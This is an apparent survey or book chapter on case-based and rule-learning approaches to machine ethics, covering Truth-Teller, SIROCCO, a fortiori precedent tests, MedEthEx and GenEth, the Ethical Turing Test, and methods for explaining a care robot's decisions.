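Truth-Teller, an early program, compared cases in a much richer way than by counting steps. In *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, McLaren and Ashley (1995) based their approach on a procedure by the medical ethicist Carson Strong. Strong advised people to list the principles at stake, the options, and the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type differ. For each option, they should then find a paradigm case in which it would clearly be justified, and ask which paradigm is closest to the present case. Truth-Teller makes only the comparison needed for this last step, between pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth.

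In one pair of stories, Victor is a young lawyer who must decide whether to admit his inexperience when a client needs a complex transaction he has never handled. Terry coaches a children's baseball team and must decide whether to ignore his mid-season discovery that his star player is three months too old. The program receives each story as a diagram of the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions, and the reasons for each action. It has about 80 types of relationship, and each reason is classed as fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm.

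The program works in four phases:

1. **Alignment** matches the reasons in the two cases. Victor's duty to disclose his inexperience and Terry's duty to enforce the rules of the game are different reasons, but both belong under fairness. Terry's wish to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case.
2. **Qualification** labels the strength of each reason. Clients place a high level of trust in their lawyers, so the fairness reason is stronger for Victor.
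3. **Marshaling** selects the similarities and differences worth reporting.
4. **Interpretation** turns them into English.

The resulting text gives arguments both ways. Victor's client trusts him more, but Terry's reasons for honesty are all unselfish, while Victor might also hope to gain goodwill for later business. In another case, a murderer has asked Josh for the address of his likely next victim. When the program compares this dilemma with Victor's, it reports that the two are hard to compare because a life is at stake only in Josh's.

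McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade 20 of the program's texts, on randomly selected pairs of cases, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. The ethicists also graded two texts by a law professor and a graduate student in medical ethics, without knowing which texts came from the program.

| Mean grade out of 10 | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
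| Truth-Teller (20 texts) | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| People (2 texts) | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |

Two of the program's texts scored higher than one of the human texts on all three measures. This is a respectable result for 1995, but there were only two human texts, and they covered different pairs of cases from the program's. Strong himself was one of the five graders. Several graders complained that the program's texts included no "what if" questions, and they tended to question its more abstract matches, such as grouping professional status and financial gain under "producing benefit".

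### SIROCCO and the engineers' archive

Somebody has to choose the two cases for Truth-Teller. McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, finds relevant cases itself in an archive of opinions from the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States. According to NSPE, the board dates from 1954, has seven licensed members, and has published more than 650 opinions on how the engineers' code applies to specific circumstances.

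McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argued that nobody can define principles like those in the code precisely enough to apply them by deduction. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to particular facts, and these links gradually show what the principle covers. He called this an extensional definition, or a definition by instances. On a ward, "respect autonomy" would get its meaning from the refusals in which nurses cited it, such as one where the patient understood the risk or one where the patient had refused the same drug before.

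SIROCCO uses these links to predict which principles and past cases are relevant to a new problem. McLaren compared it with a version of itself that lacked the links and with a program that searched the full text of the opinions, and SIROCCO did better than both. The first comparison is more informative because it shows that the links helped. Both comparisons were with programs, so they don't show whether SIROCCO would do better than an engineer who knew the archive.

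Users of SIROCCO and Truth-Teller have to enter cases in symbolic form. *ProEthica*, a system at Drexel University described by Rauch and Weber, uses a language model to do this. The model extracts nine types of component from the text of a case: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. A user can then, for example, look for precedents with similar roles but different actions.

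In *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, Rauch and Weber (2027) tested the retrieval on 119 of the NSPE board's cases. The system found the precedents that the board had cited at three to eight times the rate of random selection, and did better than a method that compared whole sections of text. Its success rate could still be modest. If random selection found 5% of the cited precedents, for instance, the system would find 15% to 40%. In *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, Rauch (2026) reports that evaluators with engineering training judged all five of the system's views of a case helpful. This is some evidence that engineers would use the system, but not that it would improve their decisions.

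### When an earlier decision binds a new one

As *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out, Truth-Teller and SIROCCO avoid moral judgements. They leave the decision to the user, but a robot that has to act by itself needs a test for when an earlier decision settles a new case.

Legal reasoning offers a way to decide a new case by comparing it with an earlier one, the argument *a fortiori* ("all the more"). If a court found for one side in the earlier case, and the new case is at least as strong for that side in every respect, the court should find for that side again. The philosopher John Horty has developed formal models of this kind of constraint. *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (Ilaria Canavotto and Horty, 2022) proposes that machines could acquire norms in the same way. Experts decide one case at a time, and each decision constrains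 later ones, so a body of norms builds up without anyone writing a complete code.

Let **p** be the duty profile for notifying minus that for accepting in an earlier case, and let **d** be the same difference in a new case.

- If the experts chose to notify in **p**, the robot must notify in **d** when every entry of **d** is at least as high as the matching entry of **p**.
- If they chose to accept in **p**, the robot must accept in **d** when every entry of **d** is at most as high.

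| Case | Harm prevention | Benefit | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First precedent | +1 | 0 | −2 | Experts notified |
| Second precedent | 0 | +1 | −2 | Experts accepted |
| Refused dose | +1 | +1 | −2 | Robot must notify |
| New case | +1 | −1 | −2 | Neither precedent binds |

The refused dose matches the first precedent on harm prevention and autonomy, and notifying does more good than it did there, so if notifying was right in that case, it is also right in this one. The second precedent does not apply because it did not involve the harm present in the refused dose. The test breaks the tie that counting steps produced because it depends on which side a difference favours as well as how large it is.

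In the new case, notifying is one step worse on benefit, perhaps because the supervisor's visit would interrupt the patient's sleep. The reasons for notifying are therefore weaker than in the first precedent, but the danger also makes the reasons for accepting weaker than in the second, so neither precedent settles the new case. A weighted sum doesn't settle it either, because weights of (7, 2, 2) and (5, 2, 2) for harm prevention, benefit and autonomy both agree with the two precedents, but the first set favours notifying in the new case and the second favours accepting.

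The test compares harm only with harm and autonomy only with autonomy, so it avoids the assumption that made simple addition doubtful. It can also handle the case of the nurse who ignores minor harm but treats serious harm as decisive. No fixed weights fit both her decision to accept at (+1, 0, −1) and her decision to notify at (+2, 0, −2), but the two decisions are compatible as precedents.

A few precedents can settle many cases. If notifying is always two steps worse on autonomy, and the differences in harm and benefit each range from −2 to +2, there are 25 possible cases. The first precedent settles 6 of them and the second settles 12 others, leaving 7 undecided.

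Horty's best-known model also uses the reason that the decision-maker gave. Suppose experts had judged only the refused dose, chosen to notify, and stated that the harm alone was reason enough. They would then have ranked one step of harm above two steps of autonomy, so the robot would also have to notify at (+1, 0, −2), where the benefit is zero. Without the stated reason, their decision would not have covered that case. Stated reasons let precedents decide more cases, but the experts have to be careful about what they write.

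Work on the approach continues in a project led by Horty, the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Cristinel Mateis. According to WWTF, a Viennese research fund, the project aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic regulations, into a form machines can use, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

### Who chooses the features

The test is only as good as the descriptions of the cases, and people describe cases differently. *Understanding what clinical ethical cases are* identifies nine families of methods for analysing cases in clinical ethics, and these differ considerably even in their basic description of a case. Some also consider emotions or the balance of power between the people involved. A ward using one method could store features that a ward using another would leave out.

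Leaving a feature out of the stored cases can make a precedent bind where it shouldn't. If the cases don't record whether the patient was confused, a decision to accept a lucid patient's refusal also binds the robot when a confused patient refuses.

Each feature added to remedy this makes a precedent apply to fewer new cases. Suppose the features are independent and each has five equally likely levels. A new case is then at least as strong as a precedent on any one feature 60% of the time, on all of three features about 22% of the time (0.6³), and on all of ten features 0.6% of the time. Real features are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a designer who records everything that might matter will need far more judged cases.

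### Conflicting decisions, old biases and gaps

Suppose another nurse once accepted a refusal with the difference (+1, +1, −2), even though the case for notifying was stronger there than in the first precedent, where the experts notified. The case base would then be inconsistent, and it would bind the robot both to notify and to accept when the patient refuses her dose.

Conflicts like this are likely, since physicians disagree about hard cases and individuals sometimes change their own answers. Fitted weights would average over the conflict, whereas the precedents expose it. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the Andersons count this as an advantage of building agents from ethicists' judgements, because the process forces people to examine inconsistencies that need resolving. The staff might find that the second patient had calmly explained her reasons while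 the first was half asleep. Both decisions could then be right, and the record would lack a feature that distinguishes the cases. If the staff find no such difference, they have to overrule one decision or let a senior panel's decisions take priority. The robot can't make that choice by counting precedents, because a decision can be wrong even if it has been made many times.

A single bad decision can also lead to many more. Suppose a nurse records "notify" for a refusal with the difference (0, 0, −1), where notifying did not protect the patient and only reduced her autonomy. The robot must then notify in every case that is at least as favourable to notifying, including every refusal where notifying reduces autonomy by one step and does no harm. This happens whether the nurse pressed the wrong button or the ward habitually overrides its patients.

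Biases of the second kind are hard to detect from the record. If staff tended to overestimate the danger of a missed dose for elderly patients, the harm scores already include that bias, so the decisions would look consistent and deleting the patients' ages would not help. Decisions also go out of date. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code and the law have changed. A robot's case base needs dates and regular review for the same reason. A reviewer who objects to a decision can at least find the precedent behind it and remove it.

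When no precedent binds, as with (+1, −1, −2), following the nearest one is risky. The nearest here is the first precedent, one step away, in which the experts chose to notify. The new case is weaker for notifying, so they might decide this one differently. It is safer to put open cases to the experts before the robot meets them. Either verdict on this case would also settle a second, reducing the open cases from seven to five. The experts can answer without learning that a particular patient has refused, whereas asking a supervisor at the bedside would reveal the refusal. The robot still needs a default for cases that nobody put to the experts in time.

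### Do cases need principles?

*Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* gives two reasons to doubt that a machine can simply apply an ethical theory: principles are too abstract for formal deduction, and philosophers do not agree on a theory. Comparing cases requires neither a theory nor agreement on one. In the first precedent, for example, a Kantian and a utilitarian on the same ethics committee may both want the robot to notify, but for different reasons.

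Particularists make a more radical argument for cases, since they deny that a feature must always count in the same direction. Normally, the more emphatically a patient refuses, the stronger the reason to accept her refusal. But if she has mistaken the robot for an intruder, a more emphatic refusal probably means she is more frightened, which is a stronger reason to call someone. A table of duties with fixed signs cannot represent this change in direction.

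If particularists are right, however, their view also undermines the *a fortiori* test. The test assumes that more danger always favours notifying and that a greater loss of autonomy always favours accepting. Without an assumption like this, the robot cannot infer anything from an earlier case, because any difference between the cases might reverse the verdict.

Generalists can reply that every comparison relies on principles, whether or not anyone states them. Two refusals are alike in some ways and different in others, and only a general view about what matters makes the drug's danger relevant and the colour of the curtains irrelevant. Truth-Teller's four headings and its rules for strengthening a reason also depend on such views. Generalists can add that if intuitive judgements are biased, someone needs a principle to explain what is wrong with them, and a collection of judgements doesn't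 supply one. *Taking Principles Seriously* associates machine learning from lay people's judgements with what psychologists call "System 1", fast and intuitive thinking, and formal principles with "System 2", which is slow and deliberate.

The generalist seems right that a robot cannot work from cases alone, but the principles it needs may be quite weak. The *a fortiori* test requires a list of features and the direction in which each one counts, not weights or a ranking. Where the direction can reverse, as with the frightened patient, designers can split the feature in two, recording a lucid refusal separately from a confused one. This works for the reversals they know about. They could also have the machine learn a general principle from the same cases, but that commits them to more than the *a fortiori* test does.

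### Case repositories for language models

Developers usually shape a language model's conduct by training it on people's ratings of its answers or on a written list of principles (constitutional AI). Feng and colleagues proposed extending the case-based approach to these models by adding a repository of judged cases. They started with 33 legal questions that people might ask an AI system, many of them from an online advice forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to adopt.

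In August 2023, 20 legal experts, mostly practising lawyers from the United States and Britain, discussed such questions in six online workshops. They considered whether an AI system should refuse, answer in general terms, answer with specific facts, or ask for more information. They also named the features that affected their choice. For the game company, these included whether any users were children and whether advertisers also collected data. The language model GPT-4 then wrote variations on each question. In one version the advertisers collected nothing, in another they collected data for themselves, and in a third they shared it with the company.

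In the last stage, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each type of answer would be, and correct variations that make no sense. For the care robot, nurses could point out that it matters whether the drug can wait, and patients could judge whether the robot should tell anyone. It is sensible to have experts choose the features and the public make the judgements, though the experts keep considerable power because the variations are based on the features they named.

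*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the main benefit is guidance through detailed examples. People who would never agree on a principle, or on what it means, can agree on particular cases, so a repository could accommodate more diverse values than a company's own list of principles. The argument is plausible, but its author has since begun working with the repository's developers.

A repository also constrains a language model less than precedents constrain the robot. The *a fortiori* test determines whether a precedent binds, and anyone can check the result by hand. A language model that receives a relevant case along with a question may follow it, misread it or be influenced by an irrelevant similarity. Feng and colleagues suspect that cases on which people take no firm stance make poor precedents. If the developers leave those out, the model gets the least help with the questions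 people find hardest. In May 2026, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* still described grounding a model's answers in the repository as the next step its developers envisaged.

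## Learning ethical principles from experts' cases

The two precedents left seven of the 25 possible refusals undecided. If a program derived a general principle from the same precedents, the robot could apply it to those seven as well. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have worked on this approach since the mid-2000s, using inductive logic programming.

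### How a program searches for a rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) finds logical rules that fit a set of examples. The program receives positive examples, which the rule should accept, negative examples, which it should reject, and background knowledge, such as which drugs are dangerous to miss. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) states the two conditions that a rule has to meet:

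- **Completeness:** the rule and the background knowledge together imply every positive example.
- **Consistency:** together they imply none of the negative examples.

*XAI-LAW* (2026), which presents a tool for modelling and learning legal decisions, contrasts ILP with deduction: deduction derives consequences from rules, while ILP infers rules from cases. Usually many rules meet both conditions, so the program also needs a criterion for choosing among them, such as favouring shorter or more general rules.

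According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), ILP suits ethics because it can learn from the few judged ethical cases available and because it produces rules that people can read and correct.

### MedEthEx

The Andersons' team first built Jeremy, a program named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each person affected by an action, it multiplied an estimate of pleasure, from −2 to +2, by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, then recommended the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) rejected utilitarianism because it could permit killing one person to save five. They preferred Ross's theory of duties, but Ross gave no procedure for deciding between duties when they conflict, so they set out to learn one from cases.

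Their program MedEthEx advises on a dilemma similar to that of the refused dose. A competent adult patient rejects a recommended treatment, and the healthcare worker can accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Accepting may lead to no harm, some harm or severe harm, and the patient may miss out on no benefit, some benefit or a large benefit. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The researchers trained the program on four of them, shown here as the scores for accepting minus the scores for trying again.

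| The patient refuses | Harm prevention | Benefit | Autonomy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| Relief from a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add some months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of depression | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

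MedEthEx learned from these cases to challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or forgo a large benefit. This principle determines the answer in all 18 cases.

Most of the step from four cases to 18 needs no learning, because the *a fortiori* test settles 12 of the 14 remaining cases. The antibiotic case alone settles the eight others in which the refusal is fully autonomous, since none of them has stronger reasons for trying again. The principle goes beyond the test in only two cases, where the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it risks harm but forgoes no benefit. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that extending a clause beyond its training case like this is "somewhat speculative".

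They also argue that simple weights on the duties cannot express such a principle, and their four cases confirm this. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights for harm prevention, benefit and autonomy. The second and fourth cases require *a* to be positive. The chemotherapy case requires *h* + *b* > *a*, and the antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *b*). Together, these imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible when *a* is positive. However, the result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +4 for autonomy instead of +2, the weights (3, 3, 5) would fit all four cases.

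The verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's ethicist. The researchers say the ethicist's views reflect a general consensus.

### How GenEth builds a principle

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, presented a more general system that starts with no duties and builds the list in a dialogue with an ethicist. Their example is a car that can take control from its driver. The procedure has seven steps:

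1. The ethicist enters a type of dilemma and two possible actions, such as taking control and leaving it with the driver. The first principle holds for every pair of actions in both directions, which means that all actions are equally good.
2. The ethicist enters a case, says which action is preferable, and names the relevant features and their degrees. GenEth infers the duties from these. If the worse action involves harm, for example, it adds a duty to minimise harm.
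3. GenEth subtracts the worse action's duty profile from the better one's to get a positive case. It reverses the signs to get a negative case.
4. If two cases have the same profile but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. Unless one verdict is wrong, the ethicist has to add a feature that distinguishes the cases or a wider range of degrees.
5. GenEth creates a clause with a lower bound for each duty. Every bound starts at its lowest possible value, so the clause covers all cases. GenEth then raises the bounds until the clause covers no negative case.
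6. If some positive cases are no longer covered, GenEth adds another clause and raises its bounds in the same way. It stops when the clauses together cover every positive case and no negative one.
7. The ethicist reads the principle in English and can enter another case, after which the search starts again.

An action is preferable if at least one clause holds, and a clause holds if the difference on every duty is at least that duty's bound. Step 4 deals with the conflict described earlier between two nurses who judged the same profile differently. It would prompt the staff to record that one patient was half asleep.

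The principle learned from six driving cases has five clauses. One makes an action preferable whenever it is better at staying in lane. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. Under that clause, taking control and steering back is preferable. Under two others, leaving the driver alone is preferable, because it prevents a collision and saves a life. Each action is therefore preferable to the other under the principle, so the two tie.

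None of the six cases involved a conflict between staying in the lane and protecting someone's life, so nothing made GenEth raise the other bounds in that clause. Anderson and Anderson say that the principle does not cover everything a driver may face and that more cases would refine it. Entering the pedestrian case would correct this mistake, but only if someone thinks to include it.

### A principle from the two precedents

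The same procedure works on the care robot's precedents. Experts chose "notify" in the first case and "accept" in the second, so the order of subtraction is reversed.

| Comparison | Harm prevention | Benefit | Autonomy | The principle must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First precedent: notify over accept | +1 | 0 | −2 | Hold |
| First precedent reversed | −1 | 0 | +2 | Fail |
| Second precedent: accept over notify | 0 | −1 | +2 | Hold |
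| Second precedent reversed | 0 | +1 | −2 | Fail |

The first clause starts with the bounds (−2, −2, −2). GenEth has to raise the harm-prevention bound to 1 to exclude both negative cases and keep the first positive one. The clause then does not cover the second positive case, so a second clause is necessary. Its harm-prevention bound has to be 0 to exclude (−1, 0, +2), and its autonomy bound has to be above −2 to exclude (0, +1, −2).

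Any autonomy bound from −1 to +2 fits the precedents. GenEth would choose −1, the most general. But then the second clause would also favour notifying when it achieves nothing and costs one step of autonomy, and the two options would tie. A bound of 1 avoids this and gives the following principle:

*Prefer an action if its harm-prevention difference is at least 1, or if that difference is at least 0 and its autonomy difference is at least 1.*

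With whole-number scores, this amounts to ranking harm prevention above autonomy and ignoring benefit. For the refused dose, (+1, +1, −2), the robot notifies, which agrees with the *a fortiori* test. Every principle of this form must agree with that test because its bounds are minimums, so a clause that covers a precedent also covers every case at least as strong.

The precedents did not decide the case (+1, −1, −2). Under the principle's first clause, the robot should notify. Accepting scores (−1, +1, +2) and satisfies neither clause. The principle also decides the other six open cases.

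The precedents alone do not justify this step. Suppose the first clause also required a benefit difference of at least 0, and a third clause preferred any action that was at least 1 better on both benefit and autonomy. This principle also fits both precedents, but under it the robot should accept. The original principle has two clauses instead of three, and simplicity is a reasonable basis for choosing between hypotheses, but it isn't moral evidence. The original principle omits benefit because the two cases could be told apart without it. No expert said that benefit doesn't matter, and in MedEthEx's surgery case, a large benefit did justify challenging the patient.

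Anderson and colleagues defend such steps as assumptions that hold until contrary evidence appears, and GenEth's conclusions about untested cases are also provisional. This is sensible while an ethicist is still entering cases. On a ward, however, the contrary evidence might appear only after the robot has reported a patient's refusal against her wishes.

### A robot that ranks its actions

The Andersons also used GenEth for the choice in the running case, whether to notify an overseer when someone refuses medication. The principle it learned, given by Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, prefers an action if at least one of these clauses holds:

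- The harm-prevention difference is at least 1.
- The benefit difference is at least 3.
- The harm-prevention difference is at least −1, the benefit difference at least −3 and the autonomy difference at least −1.

This published principle gives another tie when applied to the refused dose. Notifying satisfies the first clause, and accepting, with differences of (−1, −1, +2), satisfies the third. The tie comes from how notifying is scored for preventing harm, which is 0 in the running case but +1 in the Andersons' own example. If notifying scored +1 on both harm prevention and benefit, its differences from accepting would be (+2, +2, −2), and the principle would favour only notifying. Whoever scores a new case must therefore follow the conventions used to score the training cases.

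A robot with more than two options gives each action a profile of duty scores, uses its principle to compare the actions in pairs, and performs the one that ranks highest. Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with ETHEL, an imagined robot in an assisted living facility. ETHEL reminds a resident to take a medicine that will make him more comfortable, and he puts it off because he is in a conversation. Respect for autonomy outweighs the small benefit, so the robot accepts the delay and continues its rounds. Later he ignores a second reminder, and a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in much pain without the medicine. The duty scores have changed, and the same principle now puts preventing harm first, so ETHEL informs a nurse.

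Sorting actions by how ethical they are can also lead the robot to act, whereas a veto can only stop it. For example, when a distressed resident asks for a nurse, fetching one moves to the top of the list.

But sorting works properly only if the comparisons are consistent with each other, and the learning procedure does not guarantee this. For example, suppose three actions differ only in harm prevention, with scores of +1, 0 and −1. Under the medication principle, the middle action ties with both of the others, but the first beats the third. The Andersons' method assumes that actions fall into separate groups of equally good options, and these three do not.

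The Andersons built a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believed it was the first robot to choose its actions using an ethical principle. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes later versions in simulation and on a physical robot.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with the system's. The test has no fixed pass mark. The questions described dilemmas in medication reminding, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The only detail in one driving question was that the driver was mildly exceeding the speed limit.

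The five ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. This was only partly an independent test, because about 60% of the questions were cases from which GenEth had learned its principles, and a complete and consistent principle automatically reproduces the verdicts on those cases. One of the five was also the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%.

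The system never faced disagreement from a majority of the five ethicists on any of the 28 dilemmas, which Anderson and Anderson take as evidence of a consensus. Their figures also allow a less favourable reading, because the four outside ethicists split evenly on six dilemmas. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 dilemmas, with at most two on each, so six must have had two dissenters, and the project's ethicist never dissented.

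The test shows that a few readable clauses can reproduce most of a small panel's answers, including those of people who had no part in training the system. No simpler rule, such as "always prevent the greater harm", was tested on the same questions, so the learning may not have been necessary. The test also didn't check whether a robot could score a real situation correctly. The Andersons expected that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features would raise agreement. It probably would, but it would also give the ethicists less chance to object that the system had considered the wrong features.

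### Learning from facts instead of scores

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, doubted that anyone can grade duties from −2 to 2. They instead used ILP to learn rules for which facts make an action unethical. They worked on customer service, where a company's code of ethics may require honesty without defining what that means in a conversation. The rules were meant for judging employees' replies, and the longer-term aim was to build ethical chatbots.

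In one scenario, an employee promotes a product as environmentally friendly, although this has nothing to do with the customer's question. The researchers gave the program this reply and two other unethical ones, all of which were irrelevant and used a sensitive slogan. They also gave it two acceptable replies, which were relevant and used no such slogan. The program learned in under two seconds that a reply is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan and is irrelevant.

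The rule is plausible, but the examples don't establish it, because either of its conditions alone would separate the five replies equally well. If a customer asked whether the product was environmentally friendly, a chatbot that had learned only to avoid sensitive slogans would classify an honest yes as unethical. An example of an acceptable reply that contained a relevant slogan would rule out this simpler rule.

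From two more scenarios, the program learned not to give one client's information to another without authorisation, and not to disparage a competitor, even truthfully. It had to relearn from the whole set of examples whenever somebody added a case, and it slowed down badly as the set grew. The researchers later used a program that learns incrementally. Lisi (2020), in *Towards an ILP Application in Machine Ethics*, describes the customer-service results as coming from preliminary tests, and a trial in a real chat was still only planned in 2019.

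Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, applied the method to an imagined care-home robot called Hal. A resident asks Hal to fetch her some of another resident's insulin, and Hal consults a human teacher. From six judged examples, Hal learns that taking someone's insulin is unethical unless Hal knows that the person is not diabetic. The rule therefore forbids taking the insulin when Hal lacks this information, but it doesn't account for how urgently the first resident needs insulin, because the examples don't record this. The researchers say that having few training examples is one of their main challenges.

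More recent work combines learning and rules in other ways, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) is the closest to GenEth in spirit. Its agent starts with default rules that link facts to duties, and a "moral judge" corrects it case by case, giving both the verdict and the reason that should have prevailed. The agent adds this reason to its rules if it is missing and ranks it above the ones it had followed. In the paper's example, the agent learns to put rescuing people from the water before making sure that it pushes nobody off a bridge. The agent learns which consideration mattered directly from the correction, while GenEth has to infer this from the scores.

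*Principles2Plan* (2025) works in the opposite direction from GenEth. A language model drafts specific rules from general principles, and users revise them and rate the importance of each ethical feature from 1 to 5. This saves experts from judging many cases, but they have to notice what is wrong with rules they didn't write. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* describes a pretrained model that induces rules in new domains without retraining. Its rules, like GenEth's, are lists of alternative clauses, so the model could make the search for rules easier, though it would still need experts' verdicts.

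### Should agents act only where ethicists agree?

GenEth learns ethical principles from cases on which ethicists agree. Critics can object that these are the easy cases, so a principle learned from them is least reliable in hard cases, where people most need guidance.

Anderson and Anderson reply that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. They expect agreement in many areas where robots are likely to work, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. In their paper on healthcare agents, they add that disputed questions get most of the attention, which makes ethics look more divided than it is. Where ethicists do disagree, GenEth can show whether they differ about the relevant features, the degrees or the relative weights.

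This is a sound policy for deciding where to use robots, but it is harder to follow than it looks. Anderson and colleagues chose medicine for MedEthEx partly because they thought biomedical ethicists agreed more than other applied ethicists. Eight years later, MedEthEx's dilemma, whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, was the most disputed part of the Ethical Turing Test. The Andersons then described it as an area where robots were unlikely to work anyway. If researchers can't tell in advance where experts agree, they need to measure agreement among more than five people before they deploy a robot.

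The agreement also has to cover the cases that the robot will decide. Ethicists may be unanimous about both precedents and still disagree about (+1, −1, −2), but the learned principle gives a verdict on that case without indicating that nobody has judged one like it. A designer could keep the precedents alongside the principle and let the robot act alone only where a precedent binds. The Andersons mention attaching a probability to each clause, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind its training cases. This would identify clauses that rest on divided opinion, but not a clause that extends far beyond a unanimous case.

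A robot also cannot always stay out of a disputed case. Once the patient has refused her dose, doing nothing means accepting the refusal, and asking a supervisor means disclosing it. If the experts disagree about such refusals, the Andersons' policy implies that the ward should not give the robot this job. That may be right, but it would keep such robots out of much ordinary nursing work.

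## How an explanation is produced from rules and cases

An agent that decides by explicit rules can record every step it takes. In the refused-dose case, a robot using the two-clause principle learned from the precedents could print the six duty scores, the three differences and each comparison with a bound. The printout would be faithful because those steps produced the decision. But a supervisor who asks why the robot contacted her wants the one or two facts that mattered, and she would have to pick them out from the printout herself.

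Printouts also grow quickly. In a version of the trolley problem with one person on each track, Lindner and Möllney have HERA explain why a principle of causing no harm permits leaving the lever alone. Even with two people, the full condition has eight elements, such as whether refraining causes the first person's death and whether the second person's survival is bad. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, add that a trace of deductive reasoning may be transparent to some people but will always be opaque to others. An explanation therefore has to select from the record, and researchers have developed several ways to do this.

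### Sufficient and necessary reasons

Lindner and Möllney select parts of the formula that HERA used for its judgement. They illustrate the logic with a small abstract formula, which we can turn into a ward rule by giving its three variables a meaning:

- *r*: missing the dose risks harm.
- *c*: the patient is confused.
- *n*: the patient needs the dose now.

The robot notifies the supervisor if and only if this formula is true, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

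(*r* ∧ *c*) ∨ (*r* ∧ *c* ∧ *n*) ∨ (*r* ∧ *n*)

A prime implicant is a set of facts that together guarantee the formula, but no longer do if any one of them is removed. This formula has two, *r* ∧ *c* and *r* ∧ *n*. All three facts together also guarantee it, but they are not a prime implicant because *r* ∧ *c* is already enough.

A prime implicate is a list of facts of which at least one must be true whenever the formula is true. Again, no fact can be removed from the list without breaking this condition. The formula here has two prime implicates. One is *r*, because the robot never notifies without a risk of harm. The other is *c* ∨ *n*, because the robot also notifies only when there is confusion or urgency.

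Lindner and Möllney use prime implicants as sufficient reasons and prime implicates as necessary reasons. Suppose the patient is lucid, the missed dose is dangerous and she needs it now. The sufficient reason is *r* ∧ *n*, so the robot can say that it notified because missing the dose risked harm and the dose could not wait. The necessary reasons are *r* and *c* ∨ *n*, but HERA removes the parts that don't fit the actual situation, so *c* ∨ *n* becomes *n* because the patient isn't confused. If either *r* or *n* had been false, the robot would not have notified.

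HERA can also look for a necessary reason that is part of a sufficient one, an idea adapted from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. This usually gives the shortest explanation. In the trolley example, one sufficient reason for permitting the bystander to refrain is that refraining causes neither the first person's death nor the second person's survival. This reason is correct but odd, because nobody would object to the survival. The necessary part is only that refraining does not cause the first person's death.

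Even the shorter reason may not satisfy a critic, because it depends on HERA's convention that refraining never causes anything. Someone who thinks the bystander should have acted would dispute that convention.

The method works on the formula the agent has already used, so it needs no extra information. But it can be slow, because the program lists every prime implicant, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Explaining the trolley judgement under the principle of double effect took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. Lindner and Möllney expected better algorithms to help.

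### Arguments that attack one another

The Andersons' eldercare robot sorted its actions with a principle learned from cases, but it could not explain the result. The knowledge needed for an explanation was scattered among the duty scores, the clauses of the principle, the original cases and a decision tree that turned perceptions into scores. Liao and colleagues made some of this knowledge explicit by representing the scores and clauses as arguments.

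In their example, the robot has reminded a patient to take her medicine and she has refused it. The robot can choose among six actions, which it scores on seven duties. Four of the actions satisfy at least one duty, and they differ on these four duties:

| | Robot's readiness | Harm prevention | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
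| Notify the overseer | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Charge its battery | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Go and wait for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

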